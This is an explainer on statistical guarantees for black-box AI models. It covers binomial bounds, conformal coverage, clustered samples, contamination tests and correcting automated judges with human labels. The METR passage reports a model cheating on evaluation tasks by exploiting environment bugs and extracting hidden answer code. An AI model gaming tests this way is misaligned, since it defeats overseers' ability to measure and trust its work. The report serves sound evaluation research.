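# Statistical guarantees for claims about black-box pretrained models

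## What a guarantee about a black-box model says

Large pretrained models, such as the language models behind chatbots, are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings (weights) that a developer has tuned on huge collections of text, images or other data. Most organisations that rely on such a model never see its weights. They only send requests through an interface and read the answers, but they still need to know how often those answers will be wrong. A statistical guarantee is one way to find out. It is a theorem that lets them use a sample of the model's outputs to draw a conclusion about outputs nobody has looked at yet, with a stated limit on the chance that the conclusion is wrong because the sample was unrepresentative.

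Suppose a hospital wants a model to sort incoming patient messages by urgency. Clinicians check how the model sorted 1,000 randomly drawn messages and find 12 mistakes. A standard calculation then lets the hospital state, with 95% confidence, that the model missorts at most 2% of such messages. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it does require certain conditions to hold, and the result can be meaningless if a user overlooks one of them.

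### What the user sees and what must stay fixed

"Black box" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In Quanta Magazine's *How Is AI Changing the Science of Prediction?*, the statistician Emmanuel Candès uses it for algorithms so complex that they resist analysis. A model can be a black box in this sense even when its developer can read every weight. Auditors use the term to describe access. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a study of what AI auditors need, black-box access means that the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but gets nothing more. The study compares this to crash-testing a car rather than inspecting every component.

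Interfaces to black-box models differ in how much they reveal. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next token (a word or piece of a word) according to a list of probabilities, and some interfaces return those probabilities along with the text. The user can then see how likely the model was to write something else. If the interface returns only text, the user has to estimate this by sending the same request many times and counting how often each output appears.

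Papers label these levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classifies access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", along with access to activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns incident investigation, uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records without its weights. For statistical purposes, it is enough to call access black-box whenever weights and activations are hidden, and to specify whether the user gets token probabilities as well as text, since some methods need the probabilities.

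A guarantee applies to a frozen system, which consists of the model, its prompt, its decoding settings (the rules for picking tokens) and any tools it can call, all fixed before anyone draws the sample used to certify it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) proves guarantees for judges, which are models that grade the outputs of other models. The paper requires the judged system's weights, decoding procedure and system prompt to stay the same between certification and deployment, along with the distribution of prompts it receives. The system may combine several models, and its answers to the same request may vary from day to day as long as their probabilities do not change.

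### Claims about the model, about an answer and about the world

The hospital's 2% is a claim about the model's failure rate over some population of requests. Such claims can set an upper or a lower limit on the rate. Using *BEAVER* (2025), a verifier for language models, researchers drew prompts at random from a distribution of adversarial contexts that tested privacy. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts in that distribution were risky for each of five models. On toxicity, the lower limits were 83% to 90% for three of the models, and 14% and 26% for the other two.

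A clinician treating one patient wants a claim about an answer instead. Here the system returns a set of possible diagnoses, and the guarantee is that sets produced this way contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time. Statisticians call that probability coverage. In a numerical example from Candès, an admissions office predicts a grade average of 3.4 for each of two applicants, but the interval for one runs from 2.9 to 3.9 and for the other from 3.3 to 3.5. The admissions officer should see the intervals as well as the predictions.

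Other claims are about the world, and the model is only a measuring instrument. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 10,000 news articles are misleading, and a model flags 36% of them. Reporting 36% would treat predictions as data, which Candès warns against because the model's errors bias the average. Instead, the researcher can have people label a random subset. If the model flags 38% of 500 such articles and the people flag 32%, the model is over-flagging by about 6 points. The corrected estimate is 30%, with a margin of error that reflects both samples.

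The guarantee doesn't require a good model in any of these cases. A poor model gets a high certified failure rate, long lists of possible diagnoses, or a wide margin around the 30%, so the guaranteed statement may not be worth having. Its validity depends on how people collected the data.

### Finite samples, any distribution, and what remains to assume

A finite-sample guarantee holds at the sample size actually used, whereas many textbook methods are correct only as the sample size approaches infinity. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, shows how one such method fails. This common method builds an interval extending two standard deviations on either side of the observed error rate, treating that rate as normally distributed. If a system makes no errors in the test, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval has no width and implies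 that the true error rate is exactly zero, even if the test had only a handful of examples.

A distribution-free guarantee doesn't assume that the data take a particular form, such as a bell curve or a smooth relation between a request and its difficulty. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove coverage guarantees in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that hold for every data distribution, even with a small sample and a model that fits the data extremely badly.

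Even a distribution-free guarantee relies on an assumption about sampling to connect the observed examples to future cases. Langford's results rest on a single assumption that nobody can verify, that the examples are independent draws from one source. He gives the example of predicting rain, where consecutive days influence one another and only well-separated days are close to independent. Ten messages from one patient's conversation also depend on one another.

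Many guarantees need only a weaker condition, exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a finite pile, such as a month's archive of messages, although each draw changes what remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of a pair of values, each 0 or 1, that differ with probability 3/4 and match with probability 1/4, where (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally likely. The pair is exchangeable even though you can infer a good deal about one value from the other.

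Exchangeability is useful because it determines how likely a new case is to hold each rank. For example, a calibration set might contain 99 labelled examples that played no part in building the system. Each example, along with one new case, gets a score, a number used to rank answers by how doubtful they are. If all 100 are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new case is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has exactly a 10% chance of being among the ten most doubtful. This is true even if the score is poor. Split conformal prediction, the standard recipe for building prediction sets, uses this argument. The argument fails if the 99 examples date from January and the new case comes from a clinic that joined in June with sicker patients.

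### Why the size of the model drops out

It seems odd that 1,000 examples should suffice for a system with billions of weights. The reason is that nobody is using the examples to choose the weights. Once the system is frozen, it has some true failure rate *p* on the population of requests, unknown but definite. Each randomly drawn request then produces a failure with probability *p*, like the toss of a biased coin, and the number of failures in *m* requests follows the binomial distribution. A coin's bias is equally easy to estimate whether the mechanism inside is simple or enormous. In Langford's simplest version, if *k* of the *m* requests fail, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample

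p ≤ k/m + √( ln(1/δ) / 2m ).

The margin does not depend on the number of weights in the model. For *m* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 3.9 percentage points, and exact binomial calculations narrow it when failures are rare.

Bounds on learning answer a harder question. There, the same examples serve both to select a rule and to judge it, so the rule may look good only because it suits those examples. The bound has to hold for every rule that the learning process could have picked. If there are |H| of them, a term for their number enters:

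p ≤ k/m + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

Consider a model with 8 billion weights stored at 16 bits each. Counting every possible setting makes ln|H| about 89 billion, and the margin does not drop below 100% until the sample exceeds 44 billion labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues note that the classical complexity measures typically give vacuous bounds for modern models. They get around this by counting only the bits needed to describe a small adjustment to an existing model. One configuration needs 80 bits, where an earlier scheme took 576. With 1,000 examples, the formula above gives a margin of 17 points for 80 bits and 45 points for 576 bits, though their actual bounds are tighter. Their method does not require holding any labelled data back from training, and the bound reveals something about why a judge generalises, whereas the guarantee from a held-out test depends only on the held-out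 error and the sample size.

The held-out test keeps its advantage only if the system is fixed independently of the sample. Langford describes the test as a protocol in which the learner must commit to a rule without knowing the test examples. A team that tries 50 prompts on the same 1,000 requests and keeps the best breaks this protocol, but only mildly, since correcting for the 50 candidates (|H| = 50) widens the margin from 3.9 to 5.9 points. The problem is much worse if the test questions were in the model's training data, because the weights may then depend on the sample. The only general correction in that case is the one for all 8 billion weights, which is too large to leave a useful guarantee.

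### What the guarantee averages over

A marginal guarantee of covering the right diagnosis 90% of the time is an average over both future patients and the calibration sets that the hospital might have drawn, so coverage may differ for a particular patient or calibration set. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) compares this kind of average with two stronger guarantees, one that holds the calibration data fixed and one that holds the new case fixed.

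A hospital that uses split conformal prediction draws one calibration set, so the coverage of the rule it deploys depends partly on chance. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate how much that coverage varies. If the data are independent and no scores are tied, it follows a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the error level (the failure probability that the user agrees to tolerate) and n is the size of the calibration set. At α = 10% and n = 99, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so 85% coverage would not be very surprising. At n = 999, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

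A calibration-conditional guarantee controls this luck by ensuring that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration set, the deployed rule errs at a rate of at most α from then on. This usually requires aiming for an error rate somewhat below α. With n = 999 and δ = 5%, the hospital would aim for roughly 8.5% to be 95% confident of a rate of at most 10%. The guarantee also requires independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the calibration scores settle near their true distribution.

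Conditional coverage applies to particular inputs or named groups. If the diagnosis sets cover 95% of adults, who make up four fifths of patients, and 70% of children, overall coverage is exactly 90%. The marginal guarantee holds even though the sets miss the correct diagnosis for 30% of children. A modified procedure can guarantee 90% coverage in each of a limited number of groups if there is enough data for each. Guaranteeing it for every individual input is impossible without further assumptions when inputs vary continuously. Much the same is true for free text, because almost every request is new.

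| Guarantee | Held fixed | Averaged over |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing | Calibration sets and future inputs |
| Calibration-conditional | The calibration set, apart from a fraction δ of unlucky draws | Future inputs |
| Conditional on a group | Membership of the group | Calibration sets and future inputs from that group |
| Conditional on an input | The input itself | Calibration sets and whatever remains uncertain about the right answer |

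### Questions to put to any guarantee

A guarantee holds only for the kind of inputs it was derived from. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions of a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider error margins because the test questions are only a sample of that population, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Likewise, the 42% found with BEAVER applies to a distribution of hostile contexts and cannot be extended to ordinary users.

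*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives a guarantee in two layers. The first certifies a single input if the model behaves as required under random perturbations of that input with probability at least 1 − φ. The second extends this to a population by drawing *m* inputs, computing the fraction that are certified, and subtracting a margin for sampling error. If 900 of 1,000 inputs are certified at φ = 5%, then with 95% confidence over the draw of those inputs, the model will behave as required at least 81% of the time in use, over random inputs and random perturbations together.

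A guarantee about failures depends on what counts as failure. BEAVER classifies a prompt as risky using a rule for bad outputs and a threshold, and a different threshold gives a different percentage of risky prompts. Failure can also be a property of the whole system rather than of single answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats a legal requirement as a function of the system, for instance the gap between the rates at which a hiring tool selects two groups, minus the gap that the rule allows.

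A complete guarantee also includes an error level. This often requires two numbers, the failure rate the user will tolerate and the chance that the sample was misleading, so a figure such as "95%" is ambiguous without an explanation of which one it refers to. For the hospital, a complete guarantee would be that, with 95% confidence over the draw of 1,000 messages from its own inbox, the system as configured on the day of the test assigns an urgency that its clinicians would reject to at most 2% of messages from that inbox.

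## Drawing the sample and bounding how often the model fails

To certify a failure rate, a team defines failure, names the population of inputs, freezes the system, draws inputs at random, labels the outputs and computes a bound, in that order. The order matters because the theorem behind the bound assumes that everything except the random draw is fixed in advance. If the hospital's clinicians read the 1,000 sorted messages and then decide that a borderline category shouldn't count as a mistake, the definition of failure depends on the sample, and the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

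### Defining failure and the population

The definition of failure can move the result further than sampling error does. METR (2026), a research non-profit, ran into this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with such attempts:

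| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval from 5 to 40 hours reflects uncertainty under one definition, and the other two estimates lie well outside it. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The 11.3-hour estimate measures how well the model does the tasks as their designers intended, while the 270-hour estimate measures how often it can satisfy the scoring program by any means.

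Discarding attempts in which the model cheated limits the population to tasks on which it happened not to cheat. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The hospital would have the same problem if clinicians skipped messages they found too ambiguous to grade, since the bound would then cover only the clearer ones. Counting every skipped message as a failure keeps the upper bound on the failure rate valid for all messages. Wrong labels need a different correction, which is covered in the discussion of automated judges.

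The population needs to be specific enough to draw from, such as all messages that reached the inbox in September, and each message must have the same chance of being drawn. This is easy to get wrong. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) simulated evaluations on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from 12 software repositories. When the simulation first picked repositories with equal probability and then picked tasks within them, tasks in small repositories were more likely to be selected than tasks in large ones, and the average score came out 3 to 4 points too low.

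### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose a random sample of *m* requests contains *k* failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of seeing *k* failures or fewer would be

F(k; m, p) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(m, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(m−i),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* requests fail. This probability shrinks as *p* grows, because a worse system is less likely to produce so few failures. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published the method in 1934, is the rate *u* at which the probability has shrunk to exactly δ:

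F(k; m, u) = δ.

If the true failure rate were above *u*, the probability of seeing so few failures would be below δ, so the team rules those rates out. When all *m* requests fail, *u* is 1.

The bound falls below the true failure rate *p* with probability at most δ, whatever *p* is. A higher count of failures gives a higher bound, so the bound falls below *p* only when the sample contains k\* failures or fewer, where k\* is the largest count whose bound is below *p*. (If there is no such count, the bound can't be wrong.) If the true rate were equal to the bound for k\*, the probability of k\* or fewer failures would be exactly δ. Because *p* is higher than that bound, the probability is below δ. This argument uses no approximations and holds at any sample size.

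If no request fails, the sum reduces to (1 − p)^m and the bound is

u = 1 − δ^(1/m).

If a system has no failures in *m* trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is close to 3/*m*. For 3,000 trials, that is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise the bound to 0.16%. The team can't keep drawing messages until the bound looks better, unless it uses a method designed for checking results as they arrive.

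The simpler formula from the previous section, k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/2m), comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Its margin depends only on *m* and δ, so it is just as wide when failures are rare as when they are common. The exact bound takes advantage of the fact that rare events vary less from sample to sample. For 1,000 requests at 95% confidence, the upper bounds are:

| Failures in 1,000 | Clopper-Pearson | Hoeffding |
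|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 1.9% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| 500 | 52.6% | 53.9% |

The difference is largest for rare failures, which most safety claims are about. With no failures in 3,000 trials, Hoeffding's bound is 2.2%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million trials without a failure. However, Hoeffding's inequality applies to any score between 0 and 1, such as partial credit for an answer, whereas the Clopper-Pearson bound requires each output to be a pass or a fail.

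A valid bound may still be too high to be useful, so the team should work out in advance how likely the system is to pass. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a planning tool. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 labelled examples for an 80% chance of being certified, with 95% confidence, to have an error rate of at most 10%. If the true rate is 9%, it needs more than 5,000 examples, and the numbers rise further when each of several groups needs its own certificate.

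### Two checkpoints on one cyber range

The calculation also works for successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model.

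The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the earlier one, but these runs do not establish a difference in capability. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, runs from 7% to 65% for the earlier checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. This overlap does not rule out a statistically significant difference, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant. Fisher's exact test compares the two results directly. It assumes that the checkpoints are equally capable and that the 9 successes fell among the 20 attempts by chance. Under that assumption, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur 37% of the time.

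To bring that probability below 5%, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have to run each checkpoint nearly 50 times for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint may well still be better, since it also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never completed it.

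These intervals apply only to further attempts at The Last Ones with the same budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. The ten attempts differ only through randomness in the runs, so they can't be used to estimate how success varies across networks. AISI cautions that the range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A certificate should also identify the exact checkpoint, because "Claude Mythos Preview" was the name of two different frozen systems within two months.

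### Error bars on small benchmarks

Most published error bars use the same normal approximation that gave an interval of zero width in Langford's example. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For 3 successes in 10, the approximation gives an interval of 2% to 58%, while the exact interval is 7% to 65%. For 1 success in 20, the lower end of the approximate interval is below zero.

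In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem miss the true accuracy. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 20,000 sets of test results at each of four sizes, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short. If the sample contains no failures, neither does any resample, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

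This matters because specialised benchmarks are often small. Bowyer and colleagues mention a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a machine-learning benchmark built from 75 contests. A large benchmark may have the same weakness if scores are reported separately for each small sub-task.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, a better approximation for proportions, or Bayesian intervals that start by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They find Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. This advice is sensible for comparing models on a leaderboard, but not for certifying that failures are rare. Their simulations average over accuracies from 0 to 1, and an interval can do well on average and still be wrong too often near the ends. With 0 failures in 3,000 trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 0.090%. A system that fails 0.091% of the time has a 6.5% chance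 of producing that result, so the bound would be wrong more often than the promised 5%. The Clopper-Pearson bound is wider because its guarantee holds at every possible failure rate.

When two models answer the same questions, pairing their answers makes the comparison more precise, because each question's difficulty affects both models. An exact test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such a question right. Suppose one model scores 80 out of 100 and the other 85. If they disagree on 25 questions, with the better scorer right on 15 and the other right on 10, the probability that equally good models would split at least that unevenly is 42%. If they disagree on only 5 questions and the better scorer is right on all of them, the probability is 6%. The two scores are the same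 in both cases, so the totals alone don't provide the information needed to compare the models in this way.

### Shared sources and repeated runs

All of these calculations depend on the number of independent draws, which may be smaller than the number of questions in a benchmark. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, contains many variants of each question template, and a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others. Qiu repeatedly drew samples of 100 problems in different ways and measured how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the sample contained ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary 95% interval stayed the same width, so it contained the right value only 51% of the time when the sample came from ten templates.

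Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect. If a sample has *v* items from each source, the variance of its average is larger than that of an independent sample by a factor of about

1 + (v − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. For the mathematics templates ρ was about 0.74, so ten variants of each gave a design effect of 7.7. That made the 100 problems worth about 13 independent ones. Software repositories are much less uniform inside, with ρ around 0.04, and 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 drawn at random.

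Evaluators can multiply the width of their error bars by the square root of the design effect. When Qiu estimated ρ from other questions or from earlier systems' results, the widened intervals for concentrated samples covered the right value 93% to 98% of the time. Estimating the variation between sources from the sample itself worked less well. Coverage was 85% for ten templates and zero for a single repository, because evaluators cannot learn from one repository how repositories differ. Both corrections are approximate. The team can keep the exact guarantee by drawing items one at a time from the whole population. The hospital can rely on its calculation if it draws 1,000 messages individually from the archive, even if some come from the same patient, but not if it picks 20 patients and takes 50 messages from each.

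Running the model several times on the same input creates clusters too. With *n* questions and *r* runs of each, the effective sample size is

nr / (1 + (r − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the share of variation due to differences between questions. It can never exceed n/ρ, no matter how many runs there are. If ρ is 0.5, running 100 messages ten times each gives 1,000 outputs that are worth about 180 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to the same message, they are worth 100. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest cyber tasks, those estimated at eight hours or more, 100% of the time. Even if those six had been a random sample of such tasks, six successes in six tasks would support only the claim that the model can do at least 61% of them, at 95% confidence.

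Repeated runs are more valuable when the claim covers only the questions on the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises the agency's 2026 report, notes that the usual standard error is too large for accuracy on those questions alone (benchmark accuracy), because it includes uncertainty about which questions were drawn. The usual standard error is valid for accuracy across the wider population of questions (generalized accuracy), where more runs per question can also improve precision, up to the limit above.

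The report recommends generalised linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. NIST tried them on results from 22 language models. The language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Inconsistent answers to the same question accounted for more of the variation on the logic set, so an evaluator with money for extra tests would gain more there from repeated runs. On the table set, new questions would help more, because more of the variation came from differences between questions. Mixed models often give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they rely on additional assumptions about how the data arise, so their intervals are not distribution-free.

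### Tuning on the sample that certifies

Teams usually test more than one version of a system. Suppose a team tries 100 prompts on the same 1,000 messages, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 10%. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best prompt will show a failure rate of about 7.6% by chance. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson upper bound for 76 failures in 1,000 is 9.1%, which is below every prompt's true failure rate.

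The correction for the number of candidates, introduced earlier, fixes this. It allows each of the 100 bounds only a δ/100 chance of being wrong, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most δ. In the example, the corrected exact bound is 10.7%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the margin at 95% confidence grows from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Alternatively, the team can choose the prompt with half of the messages and certify it with the other half. The margin is then 5.5 points, however many prompts the team tried. At 95% confidence, the two methods give the same margin when there are 20 candidate prompts. With fewer, correcting for the choice gives a tighter margin than splitting the sample.

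Counting candidates is harder when each new prompt depends on how the previous ones did. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, solve this for a tuning method called BBoxER. The method proposes a change to a model, compares the changed model with the best so far on the full dataset, and keeps only the outcome of the comparison. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, *b* of them can lead to at most 2^b final models, no matter how many parameters the search adjusts. Summing the chance of error over all of these gives

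P( |measured error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · 2^b · exp(−2mε²)

for a dataset of *m* independent examples. Each extra comparison doubles the number of models the search could have reached, so the number of steps that the data can support grows in proportion to *m*.

"Black-box" in this paper means that the search doesn't use gradients, the signals that normally guide training. The experiments change the model's weights, which someone with only an interface cannot do. But Labiad and colleagues prove their bounds for any way of modifying the model, so the same counting applies to an automatic search over prompts.

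For the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, another set of school mathematics questions, Labiad and colleagues calculate that their bounds permit 100 to 150 steps. By the formula above, that corresponds to a margin of plus or minus 7 to 8.5 points at 95% confidence. After 150 steps, the average gains on separate test questions were 0.3 to 2.9 points across three models. The bound therefore rules out severe overfitting but is too loose to certify the improvement. GSM8K also has 1,319 test problems that the search did not use. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.7 points for those, about half as wide, although the test set is less than a fifth the size of the training set.

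### Test questions that leaked into training

No correction of this kind is practical if the test questions were in the model's training data. The developer may not know that they were, and someone using the model through an interface can't inspect the data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to detect some leaks without seeing the training data. Public benchmarks come as files with the questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, there is no reason to expect a model that has never seen the file to assign it a higher probability than any other order, but a model that has memorised the file may assign it a higher probability.

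The tester joins the questions together in their published order and obtains the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole text. The tester then shuffles the questions, say 99 times, and repeats the calculation for each shuffled version. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled versions more probable than the published one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the model is independent of the benchmark and the questions are exchangeable, the published order is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 versions. The same argument gives prediction sets their coverage. The published order ranks first with probability 1%, so a tester who flags the benchmark only when that happens raises a false alarm at most 1% of the time. The guarantee is exact for any model and any number of questions.

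The test needs the probability the model assigns to text the tester supplies, so it won't work through an interface that returns only generated text. With 99 shuffles, the p-value can't go below 1%, and stronger evidence takes more shuffles and therefore more computing. Oren and colleagues developed a second version that splits the benchmark into blocks and, in each block, compares the model's probability for the published order with its average for shuffled orders. This version can produce tiny p-values with less computing, but its guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit.

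To see what the test can detect, Oren and colleagues planted ten test sets in the training text of a model with 1.4 billion weights. Most sets had about 1,000 questions, and each appeared between 1 and 100 times. Both versions of the test detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and the block version sometimes detected sets that appeared only twice. They also tested four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, later applied the method to open models with about 7 billion weights and flagged all but one, using a threshold of 0.001.

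The two studies tested different models and benchmarks, so they don't contradict each other. But a flag proves contamination only if the order of the questions was arbitrary. One of the flagged benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, a model may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if the file wasn't in its training data. Benchmark authors can remove this doubt by shuffling the questions at random before publishing them.

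A benchmark that passes may still have leaked, because the test relies on memorised order and can miss questions that entered the training data singly, reworded or in a different sequence. Questions that the developer could not have had are safer. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that tests models on blind datasets in a sequestered environment, beginning with image analysis. The hospital can do much the same by drawing messages that arrived after the model's release. It should draw new messages for the next certificate, because the provider has received the old ones through the interface and could train on them.

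## Using automated judges without losing the guarantee

The bounds in the previous section assume that someone has correctly marked every sampled output as a pass or a failure. Expert time is scarce, so teams often give this work to a judge, a second model that grades the first model's outputs. A judge can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, but some of its verdicts are wrong, and collecting more verdicts doesn't make the judge more accurate.

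Suppose the hospital tries a cheaper sorting model and uses an automated judge to check the urgency levels it assigns to 10,000 randomly drawn messages. The judge rejects 26% of them, and the usual 95% interval runs from 25.1% to 26.9%. If the hospital's clinicians would reject only 20%, judging another 90,000 messages would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 26%.

### Correcting the judge's average

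The first section corrected a model's count of misleading news articles by subtracting its average error on a subset that people had labelled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how precise this kind of correction is. Let f(X) be 1 if the judge rejects the output for message X and 0 if it accepts it, and let Y be the clinicians' verdict on the same scale. The judge grades *N* messages that no clinician has seen. Both the judge and the clinicians grade another *n*, drawn at random from the same population. The estimate of the true failure rate is

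(average of f over the N messages) − (average of f − Y over the n messages).

Subtracting the second term removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator". The variance of the estimate is

Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N.

When *N* is large, the second part almost vanishes and the precision depends on how much the judge's errors vary. With human labels alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n, so the judge helps if its errors vary less than the outcomes do.

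Suppose clinicians label 200 messages and reject 40 of the model's decisions, while the judge rejects 52. The judge and the clinicians disagree on 20 messages, or 10%. The judge rejects 16 decisions that the clinicians accept, and accepts 4 that the clinicians reject. Its mean error is therefore (16 − 4)/200, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is 26% − 6% = 20%.

Each value of f − Y is 1, −1 or 0, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The standard error is √(0.0964/200 + 0.1924/10,000), or 2.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of 20% plus or minus 4.4 points. The 200 human labels alone give 20% plus or minus 5.5 points. Clinicians would have to label about 320 messages to reach the precision of the combined estimate, so the 10,000 verdicts improve precision as much as about 120 extra human labels would.

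The same judge would make the estimate less precise if failures were rare. If the true failure rate were 1.2%, as in the hospital's first example, and the judge still disagreed with clinicians on 10% of messages, the corrected interval would be nearly three times as wide as the human-only one, because nearly all the variation would come from the judge's mistakes.

*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's verdicts by a weight λ, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 gives the human-only estimate, and 1 gives the original correction. *PPI++* reports that the tuned estimate is essentially never worse than either. In the example with a 20% failure rate, the best weight is about 0.65, and the margin shrinks from 4.4 to 3.8 points. When failures are rare, the weight falls close to 0, and the hospital gets roughly the same interval as without the judge.

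Clinicians can also review more of the messages where the judge is least certain. *What Statistics and AI Offer Each Other?* (Candès, 2025) describes a version in which each item has its own probability of going to an expert, higher for harder items. Dividing each observed error by that probability keeps the correction unbiased. A team that sent only the hardest items to experts would lose the guarantee, because every item needs a known, non-zero probability of being sent.

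The team must also finalize the judge before using the human labels to correct for its errors. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a review, stresses that inference is valid only if the predictions are made independently of the data used for it. If the hospital rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the clinicians on the 200 messages, the measured disagreement will be too low. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, address the case where the same scarce labels must also train the predictor. Their method trains several predictors, each on part of the labels, and measures each predictor's errors on the part it did not see. It gives more precise results than setting aside one fixed portion of the labels for training.

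### Which versions are exact

The intervals above use the normal approximation, so their 95% coverage is guaranteed only as both samples grow. When failures are few, they have the same weakness as the approximate error bars in the previous section.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a finite-sample version for outcomes that lie within known limits. It builds one exact interval for the judge's average and another for its mean error, and splits the permitted chance of error between them. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the hospital can use three of the exact binomial intervals from the previous section, one each for the judge's rejection rate, the rate of wrongful rejections and the rate of wrongful acceptances. If these have error chances of 1%, 2% and 2%, the combined interval for the failure rate runs from 12% to 29%.

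The exact interval from the 200 human labels alone runs from 15% to 26%, so adding the judge in this construction widens the interval. Exactness adds more width here because three separate intervals must all hold at once. If a better judge rejected 20% of the messages and agreed with the clinicians on all 200, the combined interval would run from 17% to 23%. A team that needs an exact guarantee should work out beforehand whether its judge is accurate enough to be worth including.

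The calculation is simpler if the claim covers only the 10,000 archived messages and clinicians label a random subset of them. The judge's average over the archive then has no sampling error, so only the judge's mean error needs an interval.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

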